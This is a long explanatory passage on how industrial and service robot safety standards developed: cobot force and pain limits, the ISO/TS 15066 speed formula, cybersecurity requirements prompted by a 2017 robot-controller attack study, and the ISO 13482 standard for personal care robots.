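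Accident surveys seem to matter most once a committee has started work, because they show which tasks its requirements have to cover. A single death can add a hazard that nobody had noticed, as happened with the pole, but somebody has to investigate it and report the finding to the people who write the standard. Neither NIOSH nor OSHA was among the 33 organisations and subcommittees on the committee that approved R15.06 in 1999. The United Auto Workers had one seat, and most of the others belonged to companies that made, installed or used robots.

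## How contact between people and robots became a set of measured limits

Early robot standards relied mainly on fences to protect people, and on slow robot speeds to protect programmers who had to work inside the fences. In 2008, companies began to sell robot arms meant to work beside people without a fence. To permit this, a standards committee had to decide how hard a robot may hit or squeeze a person, but nobody had properly measured how much force most parts of the body can tolerate.

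### Arms without a fence

*I, Cobot* (Hardin, 2016) names the Danish company Universal Robots among the first makers of what the industry called collaborative robots, or cobots. The company entered the market in 2008 with a light arm that could carry up to 5 kilograms, and large robot makers such as ABB, Fanuc and Kuka soon followed.

Makers developed collaborative robots (cobots) for economic reasons, but Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, also give a safety argument. Accidents had repeatedly happened after workers tampered with the safeguards around conventional robots, partly because the safeguards blocked their view of the process. Workers who can see the process have less reason to bypass them. A cobot can also take over heavy lifting.

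The 2006 edition of ISO 10218 Part 1 already allowed a robot and a person to share a workspace under certain conditions, and the 2011 editions outlined several ways of doing it. Hardin describes the 2011 requirements as fairly general, because the technology was still new. Integrators had to make contact as unlikely as possible and treat trapping a worker as an unwanted event, not a normal part of the job.

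If contact could still happen, integrators had to assess the risk of injury, but the standards lacked adequate requirements and test methods for collisions. Ottersbach and Huelke, researchers at the German accident insurers' institute for workplace safety, pointed this out in KANBrief's *Safe workplaces involving collaborative robots* (2010). (KANBrief is the newsletter of KAN, a German commission that represents workplace safety in standards work.) An integrator could read both parts of ISO 10218 and still not know whether a robot is allowed to hit a forearm with 100 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 kilograms.

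The committee could not simply look the numbers up. KAN asked the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation (IFF) in Magdeburg to search the German and English literature back to 1945. KANBrief's *KAN study* (2014) reports that the researchers evaluated 1,036 papers, found specific relationships between load and injury in 100, and considered only 37 relevant to cobots. Much of the research on injuries came from car safety and dealt with loads that break bones, while the committee needed data on loads that cause a bruise at most.

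### The insurers' interim limits

The German accident insurers pay for injuries at work and advise companies on prevention, so they had to give factories guidance on the cobots already on sale without waiting for better data. In October 2009 their institute, then called BGIA and now IFA, published a guide with limits for 15 regions of the body.

BGIA (2009) first specified that a collision may bruise a worker but must not cause a bleeding wound, a fracture or other damage to the skeleton. It then used a literature survey to derive three limits for each region of the body: a force for clamping, a higher force for a brief impact, and a pressure. For the hand, these were 135 newtons, 180 newtons and 60 newtons per square centimetre.

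A designer needs limits on both force and pressure because the robot's shape affects which limit it reaches first. For clamping of the hand, the two limits coincide at a contact area of 2.25 square centimetres. The edge of a gripper pressing on a smaller area reaches the pressure limit first, while a padded arm pressing on a larger area reaches the force limit first. Padding alone therefore cannot make a strong robot acceptable, and a weak robot with a sharp tool can still exceed the pressure limit.

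BGIA called its figures "orientation values" that later research might change. It also required that workers who might be hit be healthy and that the company doctor judge their fitness. This condition shows that the institute could have little confidence in the figures for anyone else.

The insurers gave their limits to the ISO group drafting ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification on collaborative robots. In 2010 Ottersbach and Huelke expected the specification's content to enter Part 2 of ISO 10218 within three years, but it took about 14.

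### Measuring pain in Mainz

The insurers' umbrella body, DGUV, funded a study to replace the estimates, which ran at the University Medical Center in Mainz from July 2011 to October 2014. The researchers measured pain rather than injury because volunteers can report pain before a machine harms them. KAN had doubts about pain as a criterion and wanted standards to define their categories by the physical load that causes pain. The eventual limits partly meet this objection because they are forces and pressures, which engineers can measure without relying on reports of pain.

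Muttray and colleagues recruited 100 healthy people between 18 and 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 worked in metalworking firms. Together with German robot experts, they chose 29 points on the body, from the middle of the forehead to the calf. A machine pressed a square plunger, 14 millimetres wide with rounded edges, against each point. The force rose by 5 newtons per second, or by 2 at delicate points such as the temple. When the pressure just turned into pain, the subject pushed a button and the plunger withdrew. The researchers measured each point three times and recorded the total force, while a thin film on the plunger recorded how the pressure was distributed.

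The film caused much of the delay. The first version creased under the plunger, and the subjects felt the folds as sharp points, so the measured thresholds were too low. The team had to develop a new plunger and film, and the main study began in June 2012, six months late. A week later, the researchers presented their method and pilot results to the ISO working group at a meeting in Mainz.

The median pain threshold was 15 newtons at the chewing muscle and 58 newtons at the tip of the index finger. Thresholds also varied widely between people, and at the fingertip they ranged from 35 newtons at the 10th percentile to 102 newtons at the 90th. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference.

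The committee had to pick one value from each of these distributions. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide for manufacturers and integrators, states that the pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 correspond to the 75th percentile. About three quarters of the subjects had already felt pain at that pressure. The limit for the chewing muscle is 110 newtons per square centimetre, but the median subject felt pain at 66 and the most sensitive tenth at 34 or less. Hardin's description of the specification, that incidental contact should cause neither pain nor injury, is therefore too generous.

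Muttray and colleagues concluded that the pain thresholds are a safe limit for healthy people. Their evidence is good but incomplete. In 12,047 measurements they saw only 16 bruises, all minor. However, each subject stopped the plunger at his or her own threshold, so the tests did not cover a robot pressing on a sensitive person with the force at which a less sensitive person stopped it.

The study also had gaps that choosing a different percentile could not fix. The researchers left out the eyes and larynx because of the medical risk, the female breast because of its sensitivity, and the feet because workers wear safety shoes. They had no sensors at the corners of the plunger, where the pressure was often highest, so they estimated it from neighbouring readings. They warned against applying the results to sick people. Most importantly for a moving robot, they measured only slow squeezing,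 not impacts.

### Four ways to share a workspace

ISO published ISO/TS 15066 in February 2016 in response to strong demand for guidance, as Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016) reports. It describes four methods of collaboration:

- With a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space.
- With hand guiding, the operator moves the arm directly, using a control device near the tool.
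- With speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the person, and the robot slows down or stops before it can reach them.
- With power and force limiting, the moving robot may touch a person, as long as the contact stays below the limits for that part of the body.

Power and force limiting is the only method that departs from the old principle that a robot moving under its own control must not touch anyone, and the only one that requires figures for what the body can tolerate.

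Those figures came from two sources. IFA's *Pain threshold map* credits the Mainz study with both the force and the pressure limits, but the notes to DGUV's table of limits attribute only the pressures to Mainz and the forces to a literature study. A comparison with the 2009 guide supports the notes, because the clamping force is the same in nine of the 12 body regions and differs by 5 or 10 newtons in the other three. The insurers' provisional estimates thus became international limits with hardly any change, although the insurers had invited later researchers to correct them.

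The committee doubled the clamping values for impacts, which ISO/TS 15066 defines as contacts shorter than half a second. People tolerate a brief blow better than a lasting squeeze, and DGUV cites earlier studies that put the factor at two or more. The limit for a hand or a chest is 140 newtons for clamping and therefore 280 for an impact. The table gives no multiplier for the skull, forehead and face. DGUV tells designers to lay out the workplace so that the robot cannot reach the head.

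A designer checks a finished workplace by having the robot strike or squeeze a measuring device with a spring about as stiff as the body part being tested. If either the force or the pressure is too high, the robot fails the test. According to DGUV, in most cases the decisive test is for a clamped hand or lower arm, and the edges of tools and workpieces make the pressure limit harder to meet than the force limit.

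### From a force to a speed

A programmer setting a robot's speed needs to know how fast it can move while keeping impact forces below the limit. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive, step by step, the ISO/TS 15066 formula for calculating that speed. The model treats the robot and the body part as two masses, and the tissue between them as a spring.

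A robot of effective mass m_R moves at speed v and hits a body part of effective mass m_H that is at rest. The tissue compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The force is greatest when both move at the same speed, which follows from the conservation of momentum and equals m_R v / (m_R + m_H). By then, the two masses together have lost this much kinetic energy:

E = ½ μ v², where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

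Engineers call μ the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. If no energy goes into friction, all of it is now in the compressed tissue. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores:

E = F² / 2k

Setting the two expressions equal gives the highest permissible speed for a permitted force F:

v = F / √(μk)

ISO/TS 15066 assumes that the robot and the body part do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary because the force peaks before any bounce could begin.

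The specification sets the robot's effective mass at half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load therefore counts as 12 kilograms. The effective mass of a body part also includes whatever moves with it or holds it in place. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms but counts as 2. A thigh counts as 75, because a standing person cannot pull it away. A hand counts as 0.6 kilograms and a chest as 40.

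| Contact with the 12 kg robot | Permitted force F | Stiffness k | Body mass m_H | Reduced mass μ | Highest speed v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 0.57 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 9.23 kg | 0.58 m/s |
| Hand held against a table | 280 N | 75 N/mm | cannot move | 12 kg | 0.30 m/s |

The calculation uses stiffness in newtons per metre, so 75 newtons per millimetre becomes 75,000. The chest is softer than the hand and has the same force limit, yet the robot must approach it at less than half the speed. This is because the heavy chest stays in place and absorbs more of the energy, whereas the robot knocks a free hand aside.

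The last row of the table treats a clamped hand as immovable, as Zanella and colleagues recommend. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permitted force for clamping but keeps the same masses in the formula, although a hand on a table cannot move away. With the change, the permitted speed falls to less than a quarter of the value for a free hand, close to the old reduced-speed limit of 0.25 metres per second. The robot must also stop pushing soon after the first blow, because a lasting force may not exceed 140 newtons.

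The formula gives one speed for the whole workspace, but a robot moving at that speed hits harder in some places than in others. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) moved two commercial cobots downwards onto a measuring device and found that the impact force could vary by more than 100 per cent within one robot's workspace. The force was generally higher near the robot's base and at lower heights. Zanella and colleagues explain that the effective mass depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. The simple rule often overestimates this mass, which slows production unnecessarily, but in some postures it underestimates the mass and allows too high a speed.

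Better calculations exist, but they require a detailed model of the robot. Jean-Philippe Jobin, chief technology officer of the gripper maker Robotiq, told Hardin that firms could either follow the "somewhat low" limits in the table or run their own tests and do the maths, which many lacked the skills to do.

### New measurements

Fraunhofer IFF has since done the experiments that were missing in 2016. *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) describes the limits in ISO/TS 15066 as preliminary because they came from a literature survey and had not been verified on people. Those reasons apply to the forces and the factor for impacts, but not to the clamping pressures from Mainz.

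The institute tested 112 people between 2015 and 2019, again funded by the accident insurers. It measured slow squeezing much as the Mainz team had done. For impacts, the researchers swung a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms against the body, a little faster each time, until the subject said it hurt. They used a small metal block to represent an edge and a foam disc to represent a padded surface. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle, so its limits remain estimates. None of the subjects suffered even a slight injury.

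The proposed limits again use the 75th percentile, here for a workforce that is 70 per cent male. Men had higher thresholds at many points, so a factory that employs mostly women would need lower limits. The table compares the proposed and earlier force limits for blunt contact, in newtons, with clamping first and impact second.

| Body region | Insurers' guide, 2009 | ISO/TS 15066, 2016 | Fraunhofer IFF's proposal |
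|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 / 210 | 140 / 280 | 60–80 / 110 |
| Abdomen | 110 / 160 | 110 / 220 | 60 / 90 |
| Hand and fingers | 135 / 180 | 140 / 280 | 120–160 / 250–390 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 / 250 | 220 / 440 | 140–160 / 200–270 |
| Lower leg | 140 / 170 | 130 / 260 | 130–150 / 260 |

For hands and lower legs, the 2009 estimates and the committee's doubling rule agree well with the measured pain thresholds. For the chest and abdomen, the ISO limits for impacts are more than twice those thresholds. The ISO limits are meant to prevent minor injury, while the thresholds mark the onset of pain, so the gap does not make the limits dangerous. Small earlier studies suggest that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force that first causes pain. On that estimate, a blow of 280 newtons to the chest would hurt most people but usually leave no bruise, though the margin is small.

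The pressure results are more worrying. Fraunhofer IFF checked the Mainz results by testing 11 people with a plunger of the same shape. The 90th percentile at the abdomen was 49 newtons per square centimetre, compared with 335 in Mainz, and most other points were also far lower. The group was small, and both teams had to estimate the pressure at the plunger's corners, so their estimation methods may explain part of the gap. But a difference this large casts doubt on the pressure limits, which were supposed to be the well-measured part of ISO/TS 15066.

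A committee that adopts the new force limits also has to replace the old stiffness values. With 110 newtons in the formula and the old stiffness, the permitted speed towards the chest in the example would drop from 0.58 to 0.23 metres per second. Behrens and Zimmermann point out that the old stiffness values came from the same literature survey as the old forces. Tests that combined the new limits with the old stiffness values would give wrong results and could endanger workers, so the two researchers derived new values from the impact data. IFA has also published a conversion table for companies whose measuring devices still contain the old springs.

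Deciding whether a cobot may cause pain at all means weighing a worker's discomfort against the factory's output, and more measurements will not settle that. The Fraunhofer researchers expected limits based on pain to make cobots slow, and suggested a wider discussion about using the onset of injury instead.

### From collaborative robots to collaborative applications

Nelson Shea (2025) explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the specification's content became part of ISO 10218-2 in February 2025. Factories had used it as a separate document for nine years. Zanella and colleagues find that the new edition keeps the specification's basic approach to contact. According to IFA's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the researchers have submitted the Fraunhofer results to the standards committees for the next revision.

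The committee did change its terminology in the 2025 edition, which no longer calls robots collaborative, only applications. An application includes the robot, the tool on its arm, the workpiece, the program and the intended use. According to Zanella and colleagues, the committee changed the term because people believed that a cobot was safe by design and therefore took too few precautions. Nelson Shea, who leads the working group, had already warned against this assumption in 2016, with the example of a weak, force-limited robot that handles a knife and so needs a guard however gently it moves.

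This shifts the burden of proof towards the integrator, who has to assess and test the whole application. A robot maker can offer force sensors and speed limits, but cannot certify in advance that contact will be harmless, because the buyer chooses the gripper and the task. DGUV recommends inspecting such workplaces every year and measuring again after a change of program or parts, since a faster movement or a sharper workpiece can push the contact above the limits even with the same robot.

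## How deliberate attack entered a standard about accidents

The force and speed limits for robots working beside people protect a worker only while the robot's control system enforces them. When ISO published those limits in 2016, many robots were already connected to factory networks, and anyone who broke into the network might have been able to change the settings. ISO 10218 had no requirement about such tampering until February 2025.

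### Why failure rates say little about attackers

Functional safety depends on a machine's control system working correctly. Failures can be random, as when a component wears out, or systematic, as when every copy of the software contains the same programming mistake. Engineers calculate how often random failures will happen and try to prevent systematic ones through careful development and testing.

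Each performance level in ISO 13849-1 covers a range of failure rates. At level d, the default for robots, a safety function may fail dangerously between once in a million and once in ten million hours. The 2011 edition of the robot safety standard required a design that could tolerate a single fault, which usually meant a second control channel. According to *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an ELE Times account by a working group member from the chip maker Analog Devices, the group argued for years over a failure rate within level d's range. It dropped the compulsory second channel and settled on a rate of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour instead.

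That rate amounts to one dangerous failure in about 258 years of continuous operation. A company with 1,000 such robots should expect one roughly every three months. Each would affect a single robot, at a moment unrelated to where people are standing. An attacker can wait until a worker is within reach, and can use the same weakness on all 1,000 robots at once. A second channel helps little if the attacker can change the software in both.

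Testing for design errors has a similar limit. A mistake that shows up only under a rare combination of inputs may never matter in production, but an attacker can search for that combination and produce it on purpose. If the maker corrects the mistake, the attacker can look for another.

The 2025 edition's new requirements for safety messages on a network illustrate the difference. Engineers usually treat the network as unreliable and have the devices at both ends check each message for errors. This check catches messages damaged by electrical interference, but it does not by itself stop somebody who knows the format from sending a false message that passes.

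### What researchers showed in 2017

Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro published the best-known demonstration, *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, in May 2017. They examined an arm and controller from ABB, one of the largest robot makers, and found that an attacker who could reach the controller over a network could take complete control of it without a valid password.

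The team then examined what such an attacker could do to the robot's work and the people around it. They changed the robot's settings to make the arm stray from a straight line by less than 2 millimetres, which can be enough to ruin a workpiece. They also changed the teach pendant's display to show manual mode with the motors off while the robot was in automatic mode with the motors on. An operator who trusted the display would think the robot was safe to approach. Finally, they prepared settings meant to force the arm beyond its physical limits. They did not run these on the robot, but a technician who normally operated it confirmed that the settings would be destructive.

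The false display matters most for a safety standard, because a display meant to protect the operator can instead put them in danger. An emergency stop that works through an electrical switch rather than software would still stop the robot, but Quarta and colleagues warn that a misled operator may react too slowly to a sudden movement.

The study covered one maker's product, and the researchers planned to test others. They argued that the results would apply widely because most industrial robots have a similar architecture. They also pointed out that makers were moving safety functions from fixed wiring into software, which gives an attacker more to interfere with.

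There is less evidence on how exposed robots were in practice. The team searched public indexes of internet-connected devices for about two weeks and found 28 industrial robots that anyone could reach directly. That is a tiny share of the robots in use, though the search covered only the largest makers and one type of connection. A robot can also be vulnerable through its factory's internal network. In one large car plant, all 259 robots were connected to central control and monitoring systems.

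The researchers also sent questions to 50 specialists in industry and universities and received 20 replies. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 30 per cent had robots accessible from the internet, 28 per cent did not restrict access to the controller, and 76 per cent had never commissioned a professional security assessment. More than half did not consider an attack realistic. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is too small for reliable percentages, but the answers suggest that many users had not thought about the problem.

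Attacks on other industrial equipment were a reason to consider deliberate attacks on robots. Quarta and colleagues cite a 2014 attack that left a German steel mill unable to shut down a blast furnace. They also cite 295 security incidents that companies reported to the American response team for industrial control systems in 2015, 22 of which reached the core of critical control systems.

ABB released software updates for the weaknesses the team had reported, but factories often delay installing updates because they fear stoppages or new faults. A vice president of the robot maker Fanuc, whom the researchers quote, said unplanned downtime could cost up to $20,000 a minute.

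### From guidance to a legal duty

ISO first addressed the problem in general guidance for machinery, *Safety of machinery* (ISO/TR 22100-4, 2018), a technical report from the committee responsible for ISO 12100. Machinery law covered intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, whereas sabotage is a crime, so ISO concluded that attacks lay outside both the law and the standards that support it. It still advised makers to consider attacks that could affect safety. The draft second edition of ISO 12100 abandons this position and tells designers to take such threats into account.

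The technical report calls safety a "rather static field" and security a "moving target", so it recommends assessing them separately. The maker first assesses ordinary hazards under ISO 12100 and chooses safeguards, then examines how an attacker could defeat those safeguards. Measures against attack follow the same order as in ISO 12100, starting with safe design.

ISO suggests first asking whether the machine needs a connection at all and, if so, whether it needs one all the time and whether outsiders need to do more than read data. For remote maintenance, it recommends controls on the machine that override remote commands and nobody can bypass through software. This is probably the advice in the report that will stay useful longest, because it works even against attacks nobody has thought of. But ISO offered all of it only as guidance and didn't give detailed specifications.

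In 2019 the IEC published a technical report on the link between security and functional safety, which it replaced in 2023 with a technical specification, IEC TS 63074. The specification deals with attacks that could stop a machine's safety-related control system from performing its safety functions. For protective measures, it relies on IEC 62443, a series of standards that security specialists wrote for industrial control systems.

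The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 then made protection against attack a legal duty. Under the heading "Protection against corruption", it requires makers to ensure that connecting another device, directly or remotely, does not lead to a hazardous situation. They must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must record interventions in that software. Under a separate requirement, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties where the circumstances and risks call for it. Lawmakers thus extended foreseeability to acts that ISO had excluded five years earlier. These duties apply from 20 January 2027.

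### How the clause reached ISO 10218

The 2017 study did not prompt the revision of ISO 10218. DIN dates the start of the Part 1 project to 1 June 2017, only days after the researchers presented their results, and a committee needs longer than that to prepare a project. The study may still have influenced the text. The forewords to the drafts give no reason for adding cybersecurity. IDEC, a maker of safety switches, cites the growing connection of robots to other equipment in its article *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026).

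| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2017 | Quarta and colleagues present their study |
| June 2017 | The revision of ISO 10218-1 begins |
| December 2018 | ISO publishes guidance on IT security for machine makers |
| February 2020 | The first draft of Part 1 goes to a ballot with a cybersecurity clause |
| December 2020 | The draft of Part 2 goes to a ballot, also with cybersecurity requirements |
| June 2021 | The second draft of Part 1 adds cybersecurity to the instruction handbook |
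| 2023 | The IEC publishes IEC TS 63074, and the EU adopts the Machinery Regulation |
| February 2025 | ISO publishes both parts of ISO 10218 |

The revision lag, meaning the time from the first public evidence of a hazard to the first published requirement that addresses it, was therefore about seven years and nine months. It is longer if we count the informal warnings about robot security that Quarta and colleagues mention. Yet the group put a clause into a draft in less than three years. ISO used almost the same limiting phrase in the foreword of that first draft as in the published edition. The rest of the document took another five years, and during that time no published edition of the robot standard required anyone to apply the clause.

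### What the clauses require

KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, written by Otto Görnemann of the sensor maker Sick, describes the cybersecurity requirements most fully, based on the final drafts of 2022. The manufacturer must assess cybersecurity and take appropriate protective measures if the assessment shows that unauthorised access to the control system creates a security risk. Part 1 lists suitable measures and refers to IEC 62443 for more detail. The committee generally considered Security Level 2 of IEC 62443 adequate for parts of the control system that can affect safety, such as starting, stopping and changing safety settings, and Level 1 adequate for the rest.

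The Analog Devices engineer confirms that the published edition requires a security risk assessment and says it refers to IEC TS 63074, which in turn refers to IEC 62443, so a maker may have to consult three sets of documents to find a detailed measure. The clause is short, and the table of contents of the 95-page Part 1 lists it on page 18, along with the clauses before and after it. A second clause covers the cybersecurity information that the maker must give users in the instruction handbook. Part 2 has its own cybersecurity clause for those who build the complete application.

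ISO 10218 refers to IEC 62443, but a maker can conform to ISO 10218 without conforming to IEC 62443 if its own assessment and measures are adequate. ISO's rules require a standard to list separately any documents whose content forms part of its requirements. Part 1 lists 28 such documents, on subjects from hot surfaces to warning signs, but none on IT security. In January 2024 the Bureau of Indian Standards proposed to adopt the final draft of Part 2, and it names no IT-security standard among that draft's references either. The Analog Devices engineer would have liked more emphasis on IEC 62443 but considers the result good, given that safety experts disagree on whether security belongs in a safety standard.

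In the foreword to Part 1, ISO says the new requirements cover cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". This excludes theft of production data and attacks that only stop the factory. This limit is reasonable, since robot safety experts have no special knowledge of trade secrets, which other standards cover.

The boundary is harder to justify when an attacker makes the robot slightly inaccurate. A deviation of 2 millimetres may not endanger anyone in the factory, so it probably falls outside the clause. But if the robot welds car bodies, the deviation could cause a hidden defect that kills a driver years later. Quarta and colleagues warned of this kind of harm. The factory's quality checks may catch the defect, but they are designed to find normal production faults, and an attacker can choose a defect that they miss.

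The scope of Part 1 also still refers to intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, the same words that ISO used in 2018 to exclude attacks. The specific clause leaves little doubt that the committee now wants makers to consider attacks, but a maker that wants to do the minimum could argue that a sophisticated attack was not foreseeable.

According to KAN, the final drafts of ISO 10218 did not support some requirements of the EU's new Machinery Regulation, including those on hardware cybersecurity. From January 2027, European makers who follow the standard will have to show separately that they meet the cybersecurity requirements, unless another cited standard covers them. The Analog Devices engineer, writing soon after the standard was published, was unsure whether it needed another update for the Regulation.

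### Borrowing another field's standard

The robot committee saved a great deal of work by referring to IEC 62443, because it could use security methods that specialists had already developed for factories and power plants. Writing its own would probably have taken years longer and produced a worse result, since the committee consisted mainly of robot designers, users and safety professionals. By contrast, before the committee could set reliable limits for contact with people, researchers had to measure pain thresholds, and the results are still changing.

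The committee also adopted another field's way of grading threats. IEC 62443 sets its levels by the kind of attacker the system should resist. Level 1 covers accidental or casual violations, and Level 2 covers deliberate attackers with simple means, general skills and little motivation. Levels 3 and 4 cover attackers with specialist knowledge and more resources. Quarta and colleagues assumed an attacker who could reverse-engineer a controller's software, which goes beyond Level 2. However, they called many of the weaknesses they found "textbook", and the ordinary precautions of Level 2 would probably have removed some of them. Level 2 is a sensible minimum for a robot in a well-protected factory, but attackers' skills can improve over the decades a robot stays in use, while its design stays at the level its maker chose.

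The hardest question is who keeps the robot secure after the sale. ISO's 2018 guidance suggests that the maker and integrator provide a way to update the software, while the user keeps the protection up to date and responds to new weaknesses. The user controls the network and decides when production can stop, but usually cannot repair the maker's software and may not know about a weakness unless the maker reports it. ISO recognises that no party has all the information needed and that none may simply hand over responsibility to another. It also allows contracts to divide the work differently.

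Safety rules make security updates harder, because a maker declares that a particular design conforms, and integrators test the finished application with that design. If an update makes the controller respond a few hundredths of a second later, the arm travels farther before it stops, and somebody has to check whether the sensors are still far enough from the arm. Under the Machinery Regulation, a user who makes a substantial modification that the maker did not plan can take on the maker's legal duties. A production manager may therefore think it safer to leave a known weakness in place, although the robot then no longer has the protection that its assessment assumed.

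As adopted in 2024, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of products with digital elements to deal with security weaknesses and provide security updates during a support period, normally of at least five years. Its main duties apply from December 2027. The Act does not oblige factories to install the updates, and many robots run for much longer than five years.

The robot committee has not yet published more detailed advice. The Analog Devices engineer expected a new technical report, ISO/TR 20218-3, to expand on the limited cybersecurity content of ISO 10218. ISO approved the project in October 2024 and registered a committee draft in March 2026, 13 months after ISO 10218 came out.

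Robots already in factories benefit least, because ISO states that Part 1 does not apply to robots made before its publication. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024. *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*, a follow-up to the 2017 study, describes such equipment as legacy systems whose designers assumed that everything on the network could be trusted. Owners cannot replace these machines quickly, so for years their protection will depend mainly on how well each factory secures its own network.

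## New standards for robots the old ones excluded

The robot committee could deal with deliberate attack by adding a clause to ISO 10218, because the robots at risk were already within that standard's scope. For machines outside the scope, it has to write a new type-C standard. ISO 10218 applies only to robots in industrial environments, so until 2014 a company that wanted to sell a robot for fetching drinks in an elderly person's home had no robot safety standard to follow. The committee has written a new standard for personal care robots and is now writing one for robots that have to balance.

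### The first standard for personal care robots

The introduction to ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) explains that new robots for services outside industry bring their own hazards. It mentions no accident. ISO (2019) calls this standard, ISO 13482, the first safety standard for service robots.

The standard covers three types of robot. A mobile servant robot moves around and does tasks such as fetching objects. A physical assistant robot supports or strengthens the user's movements, as an exoskeleton does, and a person carrier robot transports people. All three may touch people, and their users can be of any age or ability.

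Many of the clauses deal with familiar dangers such as batteries, noise and moving parts. Others reflect the new surroundings, such as the clause on people who are not aware of the robot. This hazard matters more in a home than in a factory, because visitors to a home are not trained. Other clauses deal with navigation errors, stress and incorrect autonomous decisions. The scope also extends, where appropriate, to domestic animals and property, which ISO 12100 leaves out.

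The committee had little data on contact with frail people or children. ISO warns in the scope of the 2014 standard that no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts existed at the time. ISO/TS 15066 came out two years later, but its limits do not fill the gap for frail people or children, because the Mainz researchers had tested only healthy adults. ISO wrote in the 2014 introduction that later editions might include better figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women. Ten years later, the draft of the second edition still told makers to consider whether the figures in two other standards, on approach speeds and ergonomic design, suit children and elderly people.

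The robot committee has since opened a project on "biomechanical thresholds and data", ISO 15066-1, listed in the 2026 work programme in NSAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). It could also help makers of service robots. But researchers can't ethically press a plunger against children to find their pain thresholds, so limits for children will probably have to come from accident data, models or a cautious reduction of the adult values.

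Mental stress is even harder to measure. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), written for a study group of the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, gives examples from humanoid robots. A robot that swings its arms quickly, steps forward suddenly or stands too close can frighten people even if it would never hit them. People can also trust a human-looking robot too much or become emotionally dependent on it. A committee can set a minimum distance or a maximum speed instead of measuring fear, but people differ in what frightens them, and such limits don't prevent emotional dependence.

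### Checking an autonomous decision

Under the clause on autonomy, the maker must design the robot so that its wrong decisions and actions do not create an unacceptable risk of harm. The maker can do this by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the damage from a wrong one. Suppose a servant robot has to fetch a drink from a cupboard that also holds a bottle of cleaning fluid. The maker could add a second sensor to read the label, or have the robot ask the user when it is unsure. Alternatively, the maker could allow the robot to take drinks only from a tray that holds nothing else.

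An inspector can check the tray fairly easily by looking at what the robot is able to reach and pick up. Checking the reliability of a decision requires many trials. If the robot has a probability p of making a dangerous mistake each time, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without one is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting the probability of seeing no mistakes in n trials equal to 5 per cent gives an error rate p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a mistake, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the robot errs less than once in 1,000 decisions. A robot that makes 100 such decisions a day could still make a dangerous mistake every ten days. The result holds only if the trials resemble conditions in the homes where customers will use the robot. A software update that changes how the robot decides makes the old trials less informative.

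The general wording is useful because it applies however a robot reaches its decisions, whether through hand-written rules or a large neural network. But it also lets two makers claim conformity after very different amounts of testing. The clause took up about a page in 2014 and still does in the 2024 draft, although the software that makes such decisions changed greatly in those ten years.

### Machines that do not fit the categories

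The legal scholar Eduard Fosch-Villaronga argued in *ISO 13482:2014 and Its Confusing Categories* (2016) that the standard does not make clear what personal care is, and that machines such as wheelchairs and exoskeletons are hard to classify as either personal care robots or medical devices.

ISO 13482 excludes medical devices, so the rules that apply to an exoskeleton depend on the purpose its maker states. A company can sell the same design to healthy people who want help with lifting and to patients who are learning to walk again. Both groups face nearly the same hazards, such as falling or having the machine bend a knee too far. The maker therefore has some freedom to choose which rules apply by how it describes the product.

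*On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard, 2021) identifies gaps in ISO 13482 for these robots and calls for a new standard. The case is strong. The buyer of a servant robot can read the manual and decide what to allow in the house, but a pedestrian who meets a delivery robot on the pavement has agreed to nothing and may be a small child or unable to see it. ISO 13482 also covers personal care robots, a category that a security patrol robot does not easily fit.

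ISO has acknowledged that the boundaries between ISO 13482 and the standards for similar products cause difficulty. The 2024 draft of the new edition refers makers to ISO's 2019 guide, which describes the gaps and overlaps.

### The revision of ISO 13482

ISO marked the standard for revision in July 2021, and the project began that November. According to the proposal, which the British standards body BSI published for comment, the committee wrote the first edition when the market was young and few people had experience of service robots in real use, so it paid too little attention to the differences between types of service robot. Some requirements also did not fit the parts that robot makers could buy. The committee planned to use the experience of several manufacturers that had since taken robots through certification.

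The draft was open for ballot from 27 August to 19 November 2024. Its title refers to service robots instead of personal care robots, and its scope includes professional as well as personal use. These changes partly answer both criticisms, because a patrol or delivery robot no longer has to count as a personal care robot to be covered.

The draft has new clauses on lifts, cybersecurity and data protection. Some of the security measures cover who may access the robot and whether it keeps working stably, and others cover private data. A robot in a bedroom can harm its user by sending out pictures, without touching anyone, so the committee went further than in ISO 10218, which covers security only as far as it affects safety. However, the draft's scope now refers only to human safety and no longer mentions animals or property.

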